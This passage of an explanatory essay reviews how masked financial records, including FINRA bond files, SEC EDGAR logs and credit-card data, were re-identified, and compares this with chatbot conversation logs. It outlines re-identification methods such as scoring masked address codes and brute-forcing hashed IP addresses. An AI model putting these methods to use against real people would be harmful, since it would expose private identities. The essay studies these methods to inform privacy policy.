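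BDA then objected that public-records laws might force a state university to hand over documents if a competitor requested them. Russell (2016), a lawyer at FINRA, replied that universities would have to warn FINRA before disclosing anything, claim every available exemption and give FINRA a chance to go to court. These contractual steps would delay disclosure, but a contract cannot override a statute, so the outcome would depend on the exemptions.

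The risk of theft was harder to address. SIFMA called data breaches inevitable and thought a researcher's computer was probably less secure than many systems that thieves had already broken into. Russell said the contract would set specific requirements for physical access, encryption and network security. But the contract would not bind a thief, so after a theft only the masks and the delay would protect the dealers.

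SIFMA also asked FINRA to extend access to non-profit organisations that have a research department and regularly publish reports. Its examples included the Brookings Institution, the Cato Institute and SIFMA itself, whose members include the dealers in the file. FINRA declined, citing the sensitivity of the data.

Russell also wrote that the critics had presented no evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. But the burden of proof should have been on FINRA, because only FINRA had both the codes and the names needed to try the insurance match and measure the result.

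In 2015 the Wharton School, which supplies financial data to researchers, told FINRA that it had received data with masked brokers for years and knew of no case in which anyone had unmasked a broker and published the name. It added that academics mostly do not care about the names. This is reassuring about academics' motives, but Wharton would be unlikely to hear of anyone who identified a broker and kept quiet.

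The SEC approved the file on September 2, 2016, finding the safeguards "reasonably designed" to limit the chance of exposing dealers or their strategies (*Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change*, 2016). The SEC did not discuss FINRA's percentages or the insurance dataset in the order, so the approval rests on the combination of safeguards rather than on any estimate of how often the masks would fail.

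### The municipal bond version

The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB), which writes the rules for dealers in the bonds of American states and cities, prepared a similar file at the same time. Its own reason was that outside academics could not repeat the analysis in its 2014 report on trading in these bonds, because the report relied partly on dealer identifiers they did not have.

The two files share most of their safeguards, including the 36-month delay, universities as the only buyers, and masks that differ by recipient. But the MSRB published no test. In the SEC's *Proposed Rule Change To Establish the MSRB Academic Historical Transaction Data Product* (2016), the MSRB admitted that someone could re-identify dealers in the data. It argued that its safeguards reduced the risk enough and that the benefits justified the remaining risk. It gave no figure for how many dealers trade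 a typical municipal bond, although FINRA had defended its own file by citing the larger number of dealers in corporate bonds.

Thirteen letters reached the MSRB, most of them in favour, and they show how little agreement there was on delay:

| Commenter | Preferred delay |
|---|---|
| Lawrence Harris, finance professor | 6 to 12 months |
| Association for Budgeting and Financial Management | 12 months |
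| Coastal Securities | 24 months |
| SIFMA | 48 months |

Harris believed that dealers' positions change within two months. He also wrote that re-identification would be wrong but might serve the public by revealing how much dealers mark up prices to their customers.

Harris wanted anyone to be able to buy the file, so that industry groups and others could check academics' findings. The MSRB limited it to universities because other organisations might have a stronger commercial reason to misuse it. This makes research harder to check, since a critic outside a university cannot rerun a study on the same data.

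Several academics worried more about liability. The draft agreement made a university responsible for breaches by anyone who received the data, or work based on it, through the university. The Association for Budgeting and Financial Management proposed limiting damages to twice the price of the data. At the eventual price of $500 per year of data, a university that bought one year would have risked $1,000, which would have deterred almost no one. The MSRB said it expected to keep a provision similar to the original.

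Bart Hildreth, a professor at Georgia State University and former MSRB board member, predicted in The Bond Buyer's *Why dealers and academics are clashing over MSRB trade data proposal* that the legal rules would keep many people from using the file. Strict contract terms may deter careful universities as well as careless ones.

The MSRB was more candid than FINRA about the risk of theft. It agreed that it could not guarantee the security of data in academics' hands, according to the SEC (2016), which approved the municipal file on September 13. The MSRB said it would encrypt the data for delivery and require academics to keep it reasonably secure afterwards.

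### After the launch

Both files went on sale on the same day in February 2017. FINRA's first release covered trades from 2002 to 2013 and cost $500 per calendar year, plus a $500 set-up fee. According to FINRA's *SEC Approves Rule Amendment*, the release included some trades that FINRA had never published, such as those in riskier bonds from before its live feed covered them. Universities therefore received previously unpublished trades as well as old public data with codes added.

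Bond Case Briefs' *MSRB Academic Trade Data Product Available Feb. 27* reports that dealers still had objections. SIFMA felt the MSRB had largely dismissed its concerns, and BDA thought it very likely that private companies would end up with the full trading history, including dealer names.

That prediction is hard to check from outside, because anyone who unmasked a dealer would have broken the contract and had good reason to keep the result private. FINRA said it would monitor the file's use and might change or withdraw the file if academics identified dealers. FINRA's later article *TRACE, Market Research and Policy Making* still presented the file as available and said the file allowed analysis "that otherwise would be impossible". This suggests that FINRA had not found a serious breach by then, though it might not have noticed a quiet one.

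## How have masked financial records been unmasked?

Anyone who unmasked the dealers in FINRA's academic file would have had reason to keep quiet, but researchers broke the code in another masked record and published the key in a journal.

### A public log of who read what

EDGAR is the SEC's free online database of the reports that companies, funds and executives must file. The SEC has published logs of the site's traffic. Each row gives a visitor's internet address, the document they opened, and the time to the second. The older set of logs covers January 2003 to June 2017, according to the SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015).

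Such a log can be sensitive even though every document it lists is public. A fund that opens the bakery chain's filings every day for two weeks may be about to buy the chain's shares.

Most internet addresses in this period had four parts, each a number from 0 to 255, as in the made-up address 203.0.113.150. The SEC left the first three parts visible and replaced the fourth with three letters, so the log would show this address as 203.0.113.jcd. According to the SEC's description of the data, every address ending in 150 has the same letters "across all files". Researchers could therefore follow one visitor for years.

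The three visible parts of the IP address narrow the visitor down to 256 addresses. A large firm may hold all 256, in which case a list of address owners is enough to identify it.

The letters were also weak because a researcher can solve one code at a time, choosing among 256 numbers. Nobody could try every complete key, since the number of ways to pair 256 codes with 256 numbers has 507 digits, but nobody needs to. Anyone who learns that jcd means 150 on one network also knows it for every other network in the log, for all fourteen and a half years.

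### How the code was solved

In *IQ from IP*, Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2020) needed the addresses to study how professional investors decide which stocks to research. The 2018 working-paper version (Chen and colleagues) explains how they recovered them.

The researchers had complete addresses from the logs of a busy private website. Suppose 203.0.113.jcd appears in the SEC's log, and the private log shows four addresses on the same network, ending in 12, 40, 150 and 201. The code jcd could stand for any of these numbers, so each gets a point. On another network where jcd appears, the private log shows addresses ending in 7 and 150, so 150 has two points and the others have one. After many networks, the right number should be far ahead, because the wrong ones score only by coincidence.

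For 236 of the 256 codes, no other code had the same top-scoring number. The other 20 each shared their top number with another code. The researchers gave each shared number to the code with more matches and moved the other code to its next-best number, which resolved all the conflicts in one round.

Two codes, ghf and ghg, were consistently the rarest in the log. Addresses ending in 0 and 255 are also rare because networks tend to reserve them for administration, so the researchers matched the two codes to those numbers.

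The journal article prints the complete key, in which jcd does stand for 150. Anyone can now apply it to the SEC's old files.

### What the log revealed about investors

The researchers then used a commercial database that lists the organisation behind each address. Research assistants compared those organisations with the 2,000 largest investment managers that report their holdings to the SEC, and found 779 of those managers in the log. The article names the 30 largest, including Fidelity, Vanguard, Goldman Sachs and Berkshire Hathaway.

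Chen and colleagues looked mainly at the forms on which executives and directors report trades in their own company's shares. An institution that had opened such a form from a company was 41.3 percentage points more likely to open another from that company in the next quarter. The ordinary chance was 4.8%. Institutions also kept watching the same executives.

Stocks that institutions bought after looking up an insider's purchase did better than other institutional purchases by about 3 percentage points a quarter, adjusted for risk, though that estimate only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. Stocks that institutions sold after looking up an insider's sale did worse than other institutional sales by 1.9 points a quarter, a statistically stronger result.

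The SEC published the logs with a six-month delay. When institutions traded in the same direction as an insider, they made almost half of those trades within 30 days of the insider's, so a rival reading the log would usually have been too late to copy a particular trade. But institutions watched the same companies quarter after quarter, so an old log was still a good guide to which companies a fund would study next.

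An internet address identifies only an institution. The researchers narrowed the search toward individuals by finding the managers within each institution whose holdings best matched the insider trades the institution had looked up. Those managers were more likely to share a university or a location with the insiders they followed.

Researchers also used the same logs to study possible misconduct. Institutional Investor's *Investors Seem to Know About Activist Campaigns Before They Happen* describes work by Ryan Flugum, Choonsik Lee and Matthew Souther on activist investors, who buy shares in a company and press it to change. They found that some institutions had opened the target company's filings days before the campaign became public. Some of this may be coincidence, but the pattern suggests that somebody had tipped them off. The research would have been impossible without the addresses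 in the logs. In *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner*, Flugum, Lee and Souther use the invented name JohnDoeManagement to hide the identity of at least one firm.

The SEC also exposed government readers of EDGAR, including its own staff for some periods. Chen and colleagues cite one study of the tax authority's use of EDGAR and another of the SEC's own use.

### What the later files leave out

A second set of logs covers May 19, 2020 to June 30, 2025. The SEC left out searches from its own addresses and some of the information that the older files include. It says that some of the data no longer exists and that the Freedom of Information Act protects some of it. Its notice does not mention the solved code. The logs for the nearly three years between the two sets are no longer available.

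The SEC's page still listed the older set in March 2026, and the published key works on all of it. Changing the later files could not restore the privacy of anyone in the earlier ones.

### Guessing every possible address

Giving people a new code for each use may not hide who they are if the codes come from a formula with few possible inputs. Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum for economists, gave users a different four-character name in each discussion. It made each name by running the user's internet address and other data through a hash, a formula that nobody can run backwards. But anyone who knows the formula can run it on every possible address and look for matches.

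Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen (2024), in *Anonymity and Identity Online*, guessed the formula that turned a user's IP address into a four-character name, and computed almost nine quadrillion hashes. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses but only 65,536 possible names, so about 65,536 addresses fitted each post, and a single post identified nobody. But a frequent user's real address appeared among the candidates for different discussions far more often than chance would allow.

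The researchers traced 66.1% of roughly seven million posts to 47,630 addresses. They published only one address, which almost certainly belonged to the forum's administrator, who had once offered a million dollars to anyone who could guess it. The forum changed its formula the day after they released their abstract, and again the day after they first presented the paper, but about twelve years of posts were already public.

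Publishing hashed internet addresses, as WildChat does, carries the same risk if the formula leaks. The usual defence is to mix a long secret value into every hash, so that outsiders without it cannot compute the matches.

### Hidden orders with visible numbers

In 2010, Sal Arnuk and Joseph Saluzzi accused stock exchanges of leaking their customers' plans, though not their names. The two ran Themis Trading, a brokerage firm critical of high-frequency traders, who use fast computers to make very short-term trades. In *It's the Data, Stupid*, a chapter of their book *Broken Markets*, they recall an email from an unknown account that told them to check the data feeds.

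Suppose a fund wants to buy 12,000 of the bakery chain's shares. To keep other traders from buying first, the fund can place a reserve order, which displays only a small part of the total at a time. The offer to buy 300 shares at $19.98 might be the visible part of such an order. Whenever somebody sells the fund those 300 shares, the exchange displays another 300.

*Data Theft on Wall Street* (Arnuk and Saluzzi, 2010) reported that BATS, an exchange operator, kept the same number on a reserve order and all its trades. A program reading the feed could add up 300, 600 and 900 shares under one number and infer that a large buyer was still waiting. The program's owner could then buy at $19.99, hoping the large buyer would have to pay more.

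Nasdaq's feed gave similar clues about completely hidden orders. When one traded, the feed showed its number and whether it was an order to buy or sell. If it traded in several parts, each part carried the same number.

The brokers quoted the exchanges' own technical documents, so their description of the feeds is well supported. They gave much less evidence of harm. They claimed that the feeds helped fast traders predict short-term prices with "near certainty", but did not measure how often traders did this or how much it cost investors.

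They also quoted a letter to the SEC in which SIFMA said some of its members believed that the feeds could help reveal reserve orders. SIFMA did not think the practice necessarily required new rules, and it noted that firms used the same feeds to trace their own orders and study how well their strategies worked.

The exchanges acted within months. In late May 2010, BATS let customers choose random numbers for hidden orders, as Themis Trading (2010) reported. By mid-June, BATS had not done the same for reserve orders and wanted more time, according to Themis Trading's *Data Feed Follow-up* (2010).

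Nasdaq announced in October that, from December 6, it would replace the numbers on hidden orders with zeros. Themis Trading's *NASDAQ finally removes hidden data information* (2010) reprints a Dow Jones report in which Nasdaq denied that anyone could exploit the numbers and said it made the change because customers wanted it. Nasdaq already gave linked orders separate numbers, according to the report, so its leak may have been narrower than the one at BATS.

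In a later post, Themis Trading noted that exchanges still marked trades that had involved hidden orders. These made up between 8% and 17% of trades on each of eight exchanges. A trader could still learn that a hidden order had been there, but it was harder to work out how much of it had traded.

### Four purchases

The best-known test of masked financial records is *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015), which used three months of credit-card purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops in an unnamed rich country. The records included the shop, day and price of each purchase, but no names or account numbers. All of one card's purchases carried the same random number (MIT Media Lab, *Unique in the Shopping Mall*).

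The researchers measured how many purchases an outsider would need to know about to single out one person. They picked a few purchases at random from someone's record and counted how many people in the data had made all of them. If only that person had, they counted the person as re-identified. Knowing just the shop and day of four purchases was enough to re-identify 90% of people.

Rough arithmetic shows why so few purchases are enough. Suppose 1,000 of the 1.1 million people paid at a certain bakery on Monday, and 1,000 paid at a certain restaurant on Tuesday. If the two visits were unrelated, about one person would have done both. In reality, neighbours use the same shops, so more people would have done both, but each further purchase rules out most of them.

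Knowing the approximate price as well increased the risk of being singled out by 22% on average. Women were slightly easier to single out than men, and high earners were easier to single out than low earners. How people divided their time among shops best distinguished women from men and richer people from poorer ones, but the researchers did not establish that it caused the differences in risk.

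The researchers then tried to protect people by making the data less precise. They grouped shops into clusters of 350, replaced the exact day with a 15-day window and gave only a rough price. With four known purchases per person, an outsider could single out fewer than 15% of people, but with ten, more than 80%. Blurring the data raised the number of purchases an outsider needed to know, but did not protect most people from someone who knew their habits well.

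### Is a unique record an identified person?

The study singled out records but did not attach a name to any of them. Barth-Jones, El Emam and colleagues (2015) criticised it on this point in *Assessing data intrusion threats*, a letter to Science, arguing that the researchers had not shown that anyone could reliably get the outside information. They also noted that the country probably had far more people than the 1.1 million in the data. If only one person in the data bought bread on Monday and dinner on Tuesday, somebody else may have done so too, with cash or another bank's card.

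In a reply printed with the letter, de Montjoye and his co-author Alex Pentland gave the example of a bank that shares masked records with a retailer whose loyalty scheme already has names, shops, days and prices. They added that an outsider may know which bank somebody uses, and that if the person sometimes pays in cash, the outsider only needs to know about a few more purchases to identify them.

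The critics are right that 90% is the share of people whom somebody could single out if they knew four of the person's purchases and knew that the person was in the data, not the share whom a stranger could name. But the objection about people missing from the data does not apply to every dataset. All of FINRA's dealers must report their corporate bond trades, so when an insurer's named record matches a trade in the academic file, the insurer is unlikely to have traded with a dealer outside the file. Similarly, somebody who knows that a colleague uses a certain chatbot knows that the colleague is in the chatbot company's usage log.

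Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, objected that the study's researchers had blurred the data badly and then blamed blurring in general. They asked for the card data to test better methods. The study's researchers refused for contractual and privacy reasons, so nobody outside that team could check the result. Sánchez and his colleagues had to use almost four million Californian hospital records instead, and argued that proper methods could protect those records.

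De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, answered that the hospital data looked nothing like modern behavioural data. Theirs is the stronger argument for usage logs. The hospital test relied on nine identifying details for each stay, such as age, postcode and hospital, which a publisher can blur. But a card history gains another identifying detail with every purchase, as a chat history does with every conversation.

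De Montjoye and Pentland were less consistent about what regulators should do. In the 2015 study, they called for a more quantitative assessment of the likelihood of re-identification. In their reply to Barth-Jones, they wrote that estimated probabilities "are not a useful basis for policy", because critics can lower them by changing the assumptions. Regulators still have to decide which data is safe enough to share, so this is a reason to publish the assumptions along with the estimate.

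### Common causes and their remedies

A persistent code made most of these cases worse. If each card had received a new random number every week, an outsider would have needed four purchases from the same week, and a match would have exposed only that week. But a code has to last as long as the behaviour a researcher wants to study. A misuse researcher looking for a user who asks for forty bank letters in a week needs a code that lasts at least a week. Exchanges could randomise their order numbers more easily, because most subscribers did not need to track other traders' orders.

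A small set of possible values is the easiest cause to remove. The SEC could have replaced all four parts of each address with a single random code from a secret list. The private website's logs would then have been much harder to use, because no network would have been visible to match. Honest researchers could no longer have told a hedge fund from a household, but the SEC could have added that information itself, for example by labelling each visitor as a fund, a bank or neither.

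Outside data is the hardest cause of unmasking to deal with because the publisher doesn't control it. For example, Gerken, Irlbeck and colleagues used smartphone location data with the owners' names removed to follow devices associated with the SEC as they visited company headquarters. They found that most visits took place outside formal investigations, which the SEC does not normally make public. Better codes for the phones would not have hidden the visits, because anyone can look up the addresses of the SEC's offices and the companies.

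## What has restricted market data shown, and why was access withdrawn?

The unmasked records show why regulators keep detailed market data to themselves. A study of the London Stock Exchange shows what researchers can learn when a regulator lets them use such data. In two American disputes, over futures records and a database of stock orders, regulators came under pressure to share less data or collect less of it.

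### Races that public data cannot show

High-frequency traders compete to act first on a price change. Suppose the owner of the 900 bakery shares had left them on offer at $20.03, and the price on another exchange jumped to $20.05. Two fast firms send orders to buy all 900 shares, and the owner sends a message to cancel the offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time. If one of the buyers gets there first, it makes about $18, and the exchange notifies the other buyer that no shares are left and the owner that the cancellation came too late.

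Economists call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives. The order archives that exchanges sell would show only a sale of 900 shares, because the two failed messages never changed the order book. Earlier researchers could count price differences between exchanges, but they could not tell which ones anyone had been able to exploit.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also used the failed messages. Matteo Aquilina and Peter O'Neill worked at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, and Eric Budish is an economist at the University of Chicago. The FCA used its legal power to obtain from the exchange every message to and from traders in the shares of 350 large British companies between August 17 and October 16, 2015. After dropping one day with corrupted data, the researchers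 had about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days.

Each message carried a code for the sender and a time accurate to a millionth of a second. A single clock recorded the times at the outer edge of the exchange's network, beyond which a trader's own speed no longer matters.

The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. At least one of them had to be trying to trade rather than cancel. What counts as "almost the same time" is a matter of judgement, so they repeated the analysis with limits from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds.

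The average share among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next participant by five to ten millionths of a second. About 22% of trading in these shares took place in races, or 44% with the longest time limit. The average race was worth only about £2, and winners lost money in about a fifth of races, measured one second later.

The top six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses, since a firm that enters nearly every race also loses many. They did about 80% of the trading against outdated offers but had posted only about 42% of those offers, so much of the money went from other traders to them.

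Traders who post offers have to cover these losses by charging everyone slightly more. Race profits were 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the trading outside races, or £53 for every £1 million. Investors who accepted posted offers paid an average of just over three basis points. The researchers divided the first figure by the second to estimate that ending the races would cut this cost by 17%.

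"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that the races are worth about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is weaker because it assumes that race profits elsewhere have the same relationship to trading volume as they did in London over nine weeks. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on the time limit used to define a race. Before measuring the races, Budish had already argued that exchanges should stop them by processing orders in frequent batches.

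Aquilina and colleagues (2020) first published the results through the FCA, more than four years after the trades. They reported results for groups, such as the top three and top six firms, without naming the firms. Outsiders cannot check the numbers, but a regulator elsewhere could apply the same method to its own market.

### A complaint from the exchange

The CFTC, the US futures regulator, used to bring in academics to work on confidential records that showed the account behind each trade. Themis Trading's *The Influence Of The For Profit Exchanges* (2013) singled out two papers on high-frequency trading that used this kind of data. In one, Andrei Kirilenko, a former CFTC chief economist, and his co-authors measured high-frequency traders' profits. In the other, *Exploratory Trading*, Adam Clark-Joseph argued that some of these traders place small orders at a loss to learn how the market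 will react, then profit from larger ones.

In December 2012, lawyers for CME Group, which runs several of the largest US futures exchanges, wrote to the CFTC. Reuters later obtained the letter through a freedom of information request. According to Themis Trading, the lawyers wrote that CME's customers were worried because data had "been shared with non-Commission employees". According to the CFTC's index of released records, a complaint about an outside research paper led the agency to investigate how it brings in outside consultants.

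After a two-day initial review, the CFTC's managers shut down the research programme and banned the chief economist's office from publishing or presenting any papers, according to the *Semiannual Report of the Office of the Inspector General* (2014), published by the agency's internal watchdog. Themis Trading counted 39 economists in the programme in December 2012 and 11 in January 2014.

### The argument over trade secrets

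The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs US futures markets, forbids the disclosure of trading positions and trade secrets. Under the Act, CME objected that people who were not CFTC employees had seen the records, and alleged that the published research might let outsiders work out the strategies of high-frequency traders.

The objection about access depends on whether the law treats the visiting academics as part of the agency. If it does, showing them the records was not a disclosure; otherwise it was a breach, even if the resulting paper revealed nothing.

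The allegation about strategies depends on what the papers reveal. Themis Trading, which was hardly neutral, read them and reported that they grouped traders into categories without naming any. Anyone with the papers could check this. But a paper can reveal a trade secret without naming its owner. If readers learn that small losing orders may be probes, they can copy the method or try to mislead the traders who use it.

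The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of mostly academic experts sponsored by the American Enterprise Institute, responded to CME in May 2013 with *Restricting Access to Regulatory Data*. It argued that genuine confidentiality problems diminish with time, so regulators need to restrict only recent data. It also warned that a regulator that bars its economists from publishing will struggle to hire good ones. American courts had recently been insisting that financial regulators justify their rules with credible estimates of costs and benefits, and the CFTC would need good economists to produce them.

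The lasting habits in the EDGAR logs suggest that waiting to release data protects strategies less than positions. The committee did not say how old the data should be or cite any test of how quickly strategies go out of date. Its argument also does not settle who may see the data, since an academic without permission to see a record still lacks it when the record is five years old.

### What the Inspector General found

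The OIG found too little evidence to prove that the economists had misused or improperly disclosed confidential information, but it did find possible weaknesses in how the agency as a whole controlled such information. CME's question about access was therefore reasonable, even though nobody showed that a leak had occurred.

The OIG was more critical of the managers' response. It concluded that the changes had damaged the research programme. It also found that the long delays in reviewing papers and rebuilding the agency's research capacity raised separate legal issues. It recommended restarting the programme and shortening the review of papers. Zwirb's *CFTC OIG Reports to Congress* quotes the OIG's later summary, which describes the managers' decision as eliminating two-thirds of the economists affiliated with the office.

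The Inspector General later reviewed the office again. GlobalCapital's *CFTC research quashed for political ends, finds inspector general* reports an accusation that the office had blocked studies on politically inconvenient topics. A check for confidential details also gives managers a chance to block papers for other reasons, and outsiders may not be able to tell why a paper never appeared.

The effects may have spread beyond the CFTC. An anonymous professor told Themis Trading that similar research had stalled at the SEC, and that some young academics had trouble finding jobs because they could not publish their work. This is a single account on a partisan blog, so it is weak evidence of how many people were affected.

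Today an academic who wants to write a paper with CFTC economists emails the agency a detailed proposal. The CFTC says such papers usually concern a topic relevant to the agency. This arrangement gives each outside researcher a colleague at the agency who knows the data and the rules, but a researcher whose subject doesn't interest the CFTC, or makes it uncomfortable, has little chance of getting access.

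### Secrets and embarrassment

The CME dispute involved several kinds of harm that are easy to confuse. Privacy protects people, such as a retired teacher whose savings and losses appear in a broker's records. The law also protects a trading firm's commercial interest in hiding its methods, because competitors could copy them. But a firm may also want to stop a study to avoid public embarrassment, for example if the study would conclude that the firm makes its money at the expense of pension funds, and confidentiality law was not written to prevent embarrassment.

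One way to identify the reason for an objection is to ask what would satisfy the objector. Removing names and addresses deals with much of the privacy risk. Reporting on groups of firms and waiting a few years to publish make a trading method less valuable to copy. If the objection remains after these changes, the objector probably dislikes the findings.

The public evidence does not settle what CME wanted. Themis Trading suspected the exchange of protecting its highest-volume customers from scrutiny, but the only evidence it offered was that the exchange profits from their trading. A short pause to find out who had seen what would have addressed the complaint about access. The managers went much further and banned every paper from the office, which also stopped research unrelated to the complaint.

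An AI company could raise the same mix of objections to a study of how often its model helps fraudsters. The transcripts would contain users' private details and perhaps clues to how the company detects abuse. The company might also object simply because it dislikes the result.

### A record of every order

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is the most detailed US market record. It tracks each order for US stocks and options from when a broker receives it, through any changes or transfers between firms, until it is filled or cancelled. In the bakery example, it could show that the customer who withdrew the 900 shares had bought 5,000 through another broker a second earlier. The SEC's older request system, known as blue sheets, covers only completed trades, so it would not include the cancelled offer.

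The SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in 2012, and they reported it complete in July 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), which asked the public how to change the CAT, reports that it took in 154 trillion events in 2024, while the 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year. The SEC had expected the CAT to cost about $56 million a year to run, but the original budget for 2025 was over $248 million.

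Only the SEC and the regulatory staff of the exchanges and FINRA may use CAT data, and only for regulation. They may run economic studies on it, but outside academics have no right to apply for access, and people suing each other over trades cannot get it. An exchange's commercial staff may use the records the exchange reported but not its competitors' records, which prevents exchanges from using the CAT to study their rivals' customers.

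The SEC asked in its release whether it should ever give interested firms CAT data when it proposes new rules, and how much it should summarise the data first. Firms that disagree with the SEC's analysis of a rule cannot now test that analysis on the same records.

### Taking the names out

The strongest privacy objection is that the government should not hold such a record of people it does not suspect of anything. The American Securities Association, a trade group, argued that collecting investors' personal details violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Critics also worried about hackers, and the SEC itself asked how to stop an insider from using the CAT to watch someone out of personal, competitive or political hostility.

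The SEC removed the personal details in stages, which the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) describes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Brokers no longer have to report Social Security numbers, full dates of birth or account numbers |
| February 2025 | Brokers no longer have to report names, addresses and birth years for most American individuals |
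| January 2026 | The exemption covers all customers, including companies and foreigners, and the CAT's operator must delete the details it already holds |

Regulators can still follow a customer with a masked identifier. The broker runs the customer's Social Security number through a formula and sends only the result to a separate part of the CAT, which transforms it again into a final code that the broker never sees. The same person gets the same code at every broker, so a regulator can connect the 900-share offer with the 5,000-share purchase. To learn the person's name, the regulator must ask one of the brokers.

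The double transformation matters because a Social Security number has only nine digits, so anyone with a single formula could try every possible number, as researchers did on the economists' forum. A thief who obtained both formulas, and any secret values in them, could do the same here. A long trading history under one code may also identify its owner, so removing the names reduced the harm from a theft but did not make the record anonymous.

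The names are also still exposed when brokers send them to regulators in reply to blue-sheet requests. One commenter told the SEC that a single reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. SIFMA (2026) asked the SEC to replace blue sheets for stocks and options with a secure system through which regulators could request the identities behind trades they had flagged for review. This would improve privacy because regulators would collect names only when they had a reason to look.

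### Cost, control and the proposal of November 2026

Many of the CAT's critics also had financial reasons to object. The American Securities Association, which made the constitutional argument, also sued over how the industry shared the CAT's costs, and in 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding order. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA objects to cost overruns as well as privacy and data risks, and asks Congress to pay for the CAT. The critics' interest in lower fees doesn't make the privacy risk less real. Removing names from the data does little to lower brokers' costs, though, and having Congress pay does not protect investors' privacy.

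In March 2026 the SEC approved cost-saving measures that include deleting CAT records more than three years old, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026). The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee had considered old data the safest kind to share, and FINRA makes universities wait 36 months for its masked bond trades. If the SEC opened the CAT to academics with the same delay, it would have deleted the trades by the time it could release them.

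In August, SEC chair Paul Atkins said the agency would restructure the system, after its request for comments drew hundreds of replies (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). The plan the SEC published in November would repeal Rule 613, which created the CAT, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

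Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, the SEC would take over the CAT from 29 exchanges and associations, and Congress would fund it. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same trading data. The public can comment until January 25, 2027.

The plan addresses the industry's complaints about cost and control much better than it addresses the constitutional objection. People who object to the government watching every trade would see the government own the database outright, although their names would not be in it.

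## How does a conversation differ from a trade?

The SEC could remove customers' names and addresses from the Consolidated Audit Trail because every order in it has the same few entries, and regulators can still analyse the security, price, size and time. In a chat, however, users can reveal who they are in any sentence.

Suppose a baker at the bakery chain writes to a chatbot: "I run nights at the shop that flooded in March. I've started drinking before shifts, and I can't tell Dana, my manager, because she's having chemo." The AI company can delete the baker's account name and replace "Dana" with a placeholder. Anyone who works for the chain will still know which shop flooded, and can probably work out who drinks and who has cancer.

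### Fixed fields and free text

A regulator can decide once how to treat each field of a trade and apply the rule to millions of records. FINRA caps the reported size of a bond trade, delays its publication and replaces the dealer's name with a code. These measures can fail, but FINRA knows in advance which fields every record contains. An AI company does not know what its users have typed until a person or a program reads it.

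Programs that look for personal details miss many of them. WildChat's creators had cleaned their collection with Presidio, Microsoft's free tool for removing personal details. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) ran a commercial detector over a sample of the English conversations and found personal details in more than 70% of the queries. That figure overstates the danger because it includes the names of organisations and fictional characters, but the paper also found a real passport number and access keys for services such as Telegram. About half of the translation requests contained personal details. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive subject that such detectors do not look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

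*AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that WildChat's makers removed more personal information after researchers alerted them. Copies that people had already downloaded would still contain it.

Chatbots also prompt people to reveal details. A trader fills in the same fields for every order, and the exchange never asks the reason for the trade. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sore knee. A user types two words into a search engine, but a chatbot asks how the injury happened, and the user may reply with the place, the date and the sport.

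People also reveal things without stating them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed the messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and had an AI model guess their traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. It mistook half of the women for men and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over.

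Millions of people share a country and a gender, so these guesses do not identify anyone, but they shorten the list of candidates. A wrong guess can also direct suspicion at someone else.

### Links without a code

FINRA leaves dealer codes out of its historic bond file to keep dealers' trading habits private. A writer on CircleID, a site about the internet industry, argued that the same approach would have made it much harder to identify the people in a set of search logs. In chat logs, though, the text itself can show which conversations came from the same person, even without a code.

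*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could match real conversations to the people who wrote them. The study hid who wrote the most recent quarter of the conversations, and the program compared these with people's earlier ones. In SWE-Chat, a collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, it correctly linked at least one conversation for roughly 50% to 75% of the users who had earlier conversations on file. In WildChat, it did so for up to about 10%. The program was set to wrongly link at most 10% of the users who had no earlier conversations. Random guessing linked at most 5% of the developers and 1% of the WildChat users.

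The result for developers is based on only about 30 people. Matches became rarer when the earlier conversations were older, but rewriting the text to hide each person's style made little difference. Matching a conversation to earlier ones identifies the writer only if somebody already knows who wrote the earlier ones, as an AI company usually does.

Bond dealers wanted FINRA to change their codes with every batch of data. Changing chat users' codes often would protect most casual users, who write little and on varied subjects, but it would do much less for a developer who works on the same project every day.

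### What time does to a secret

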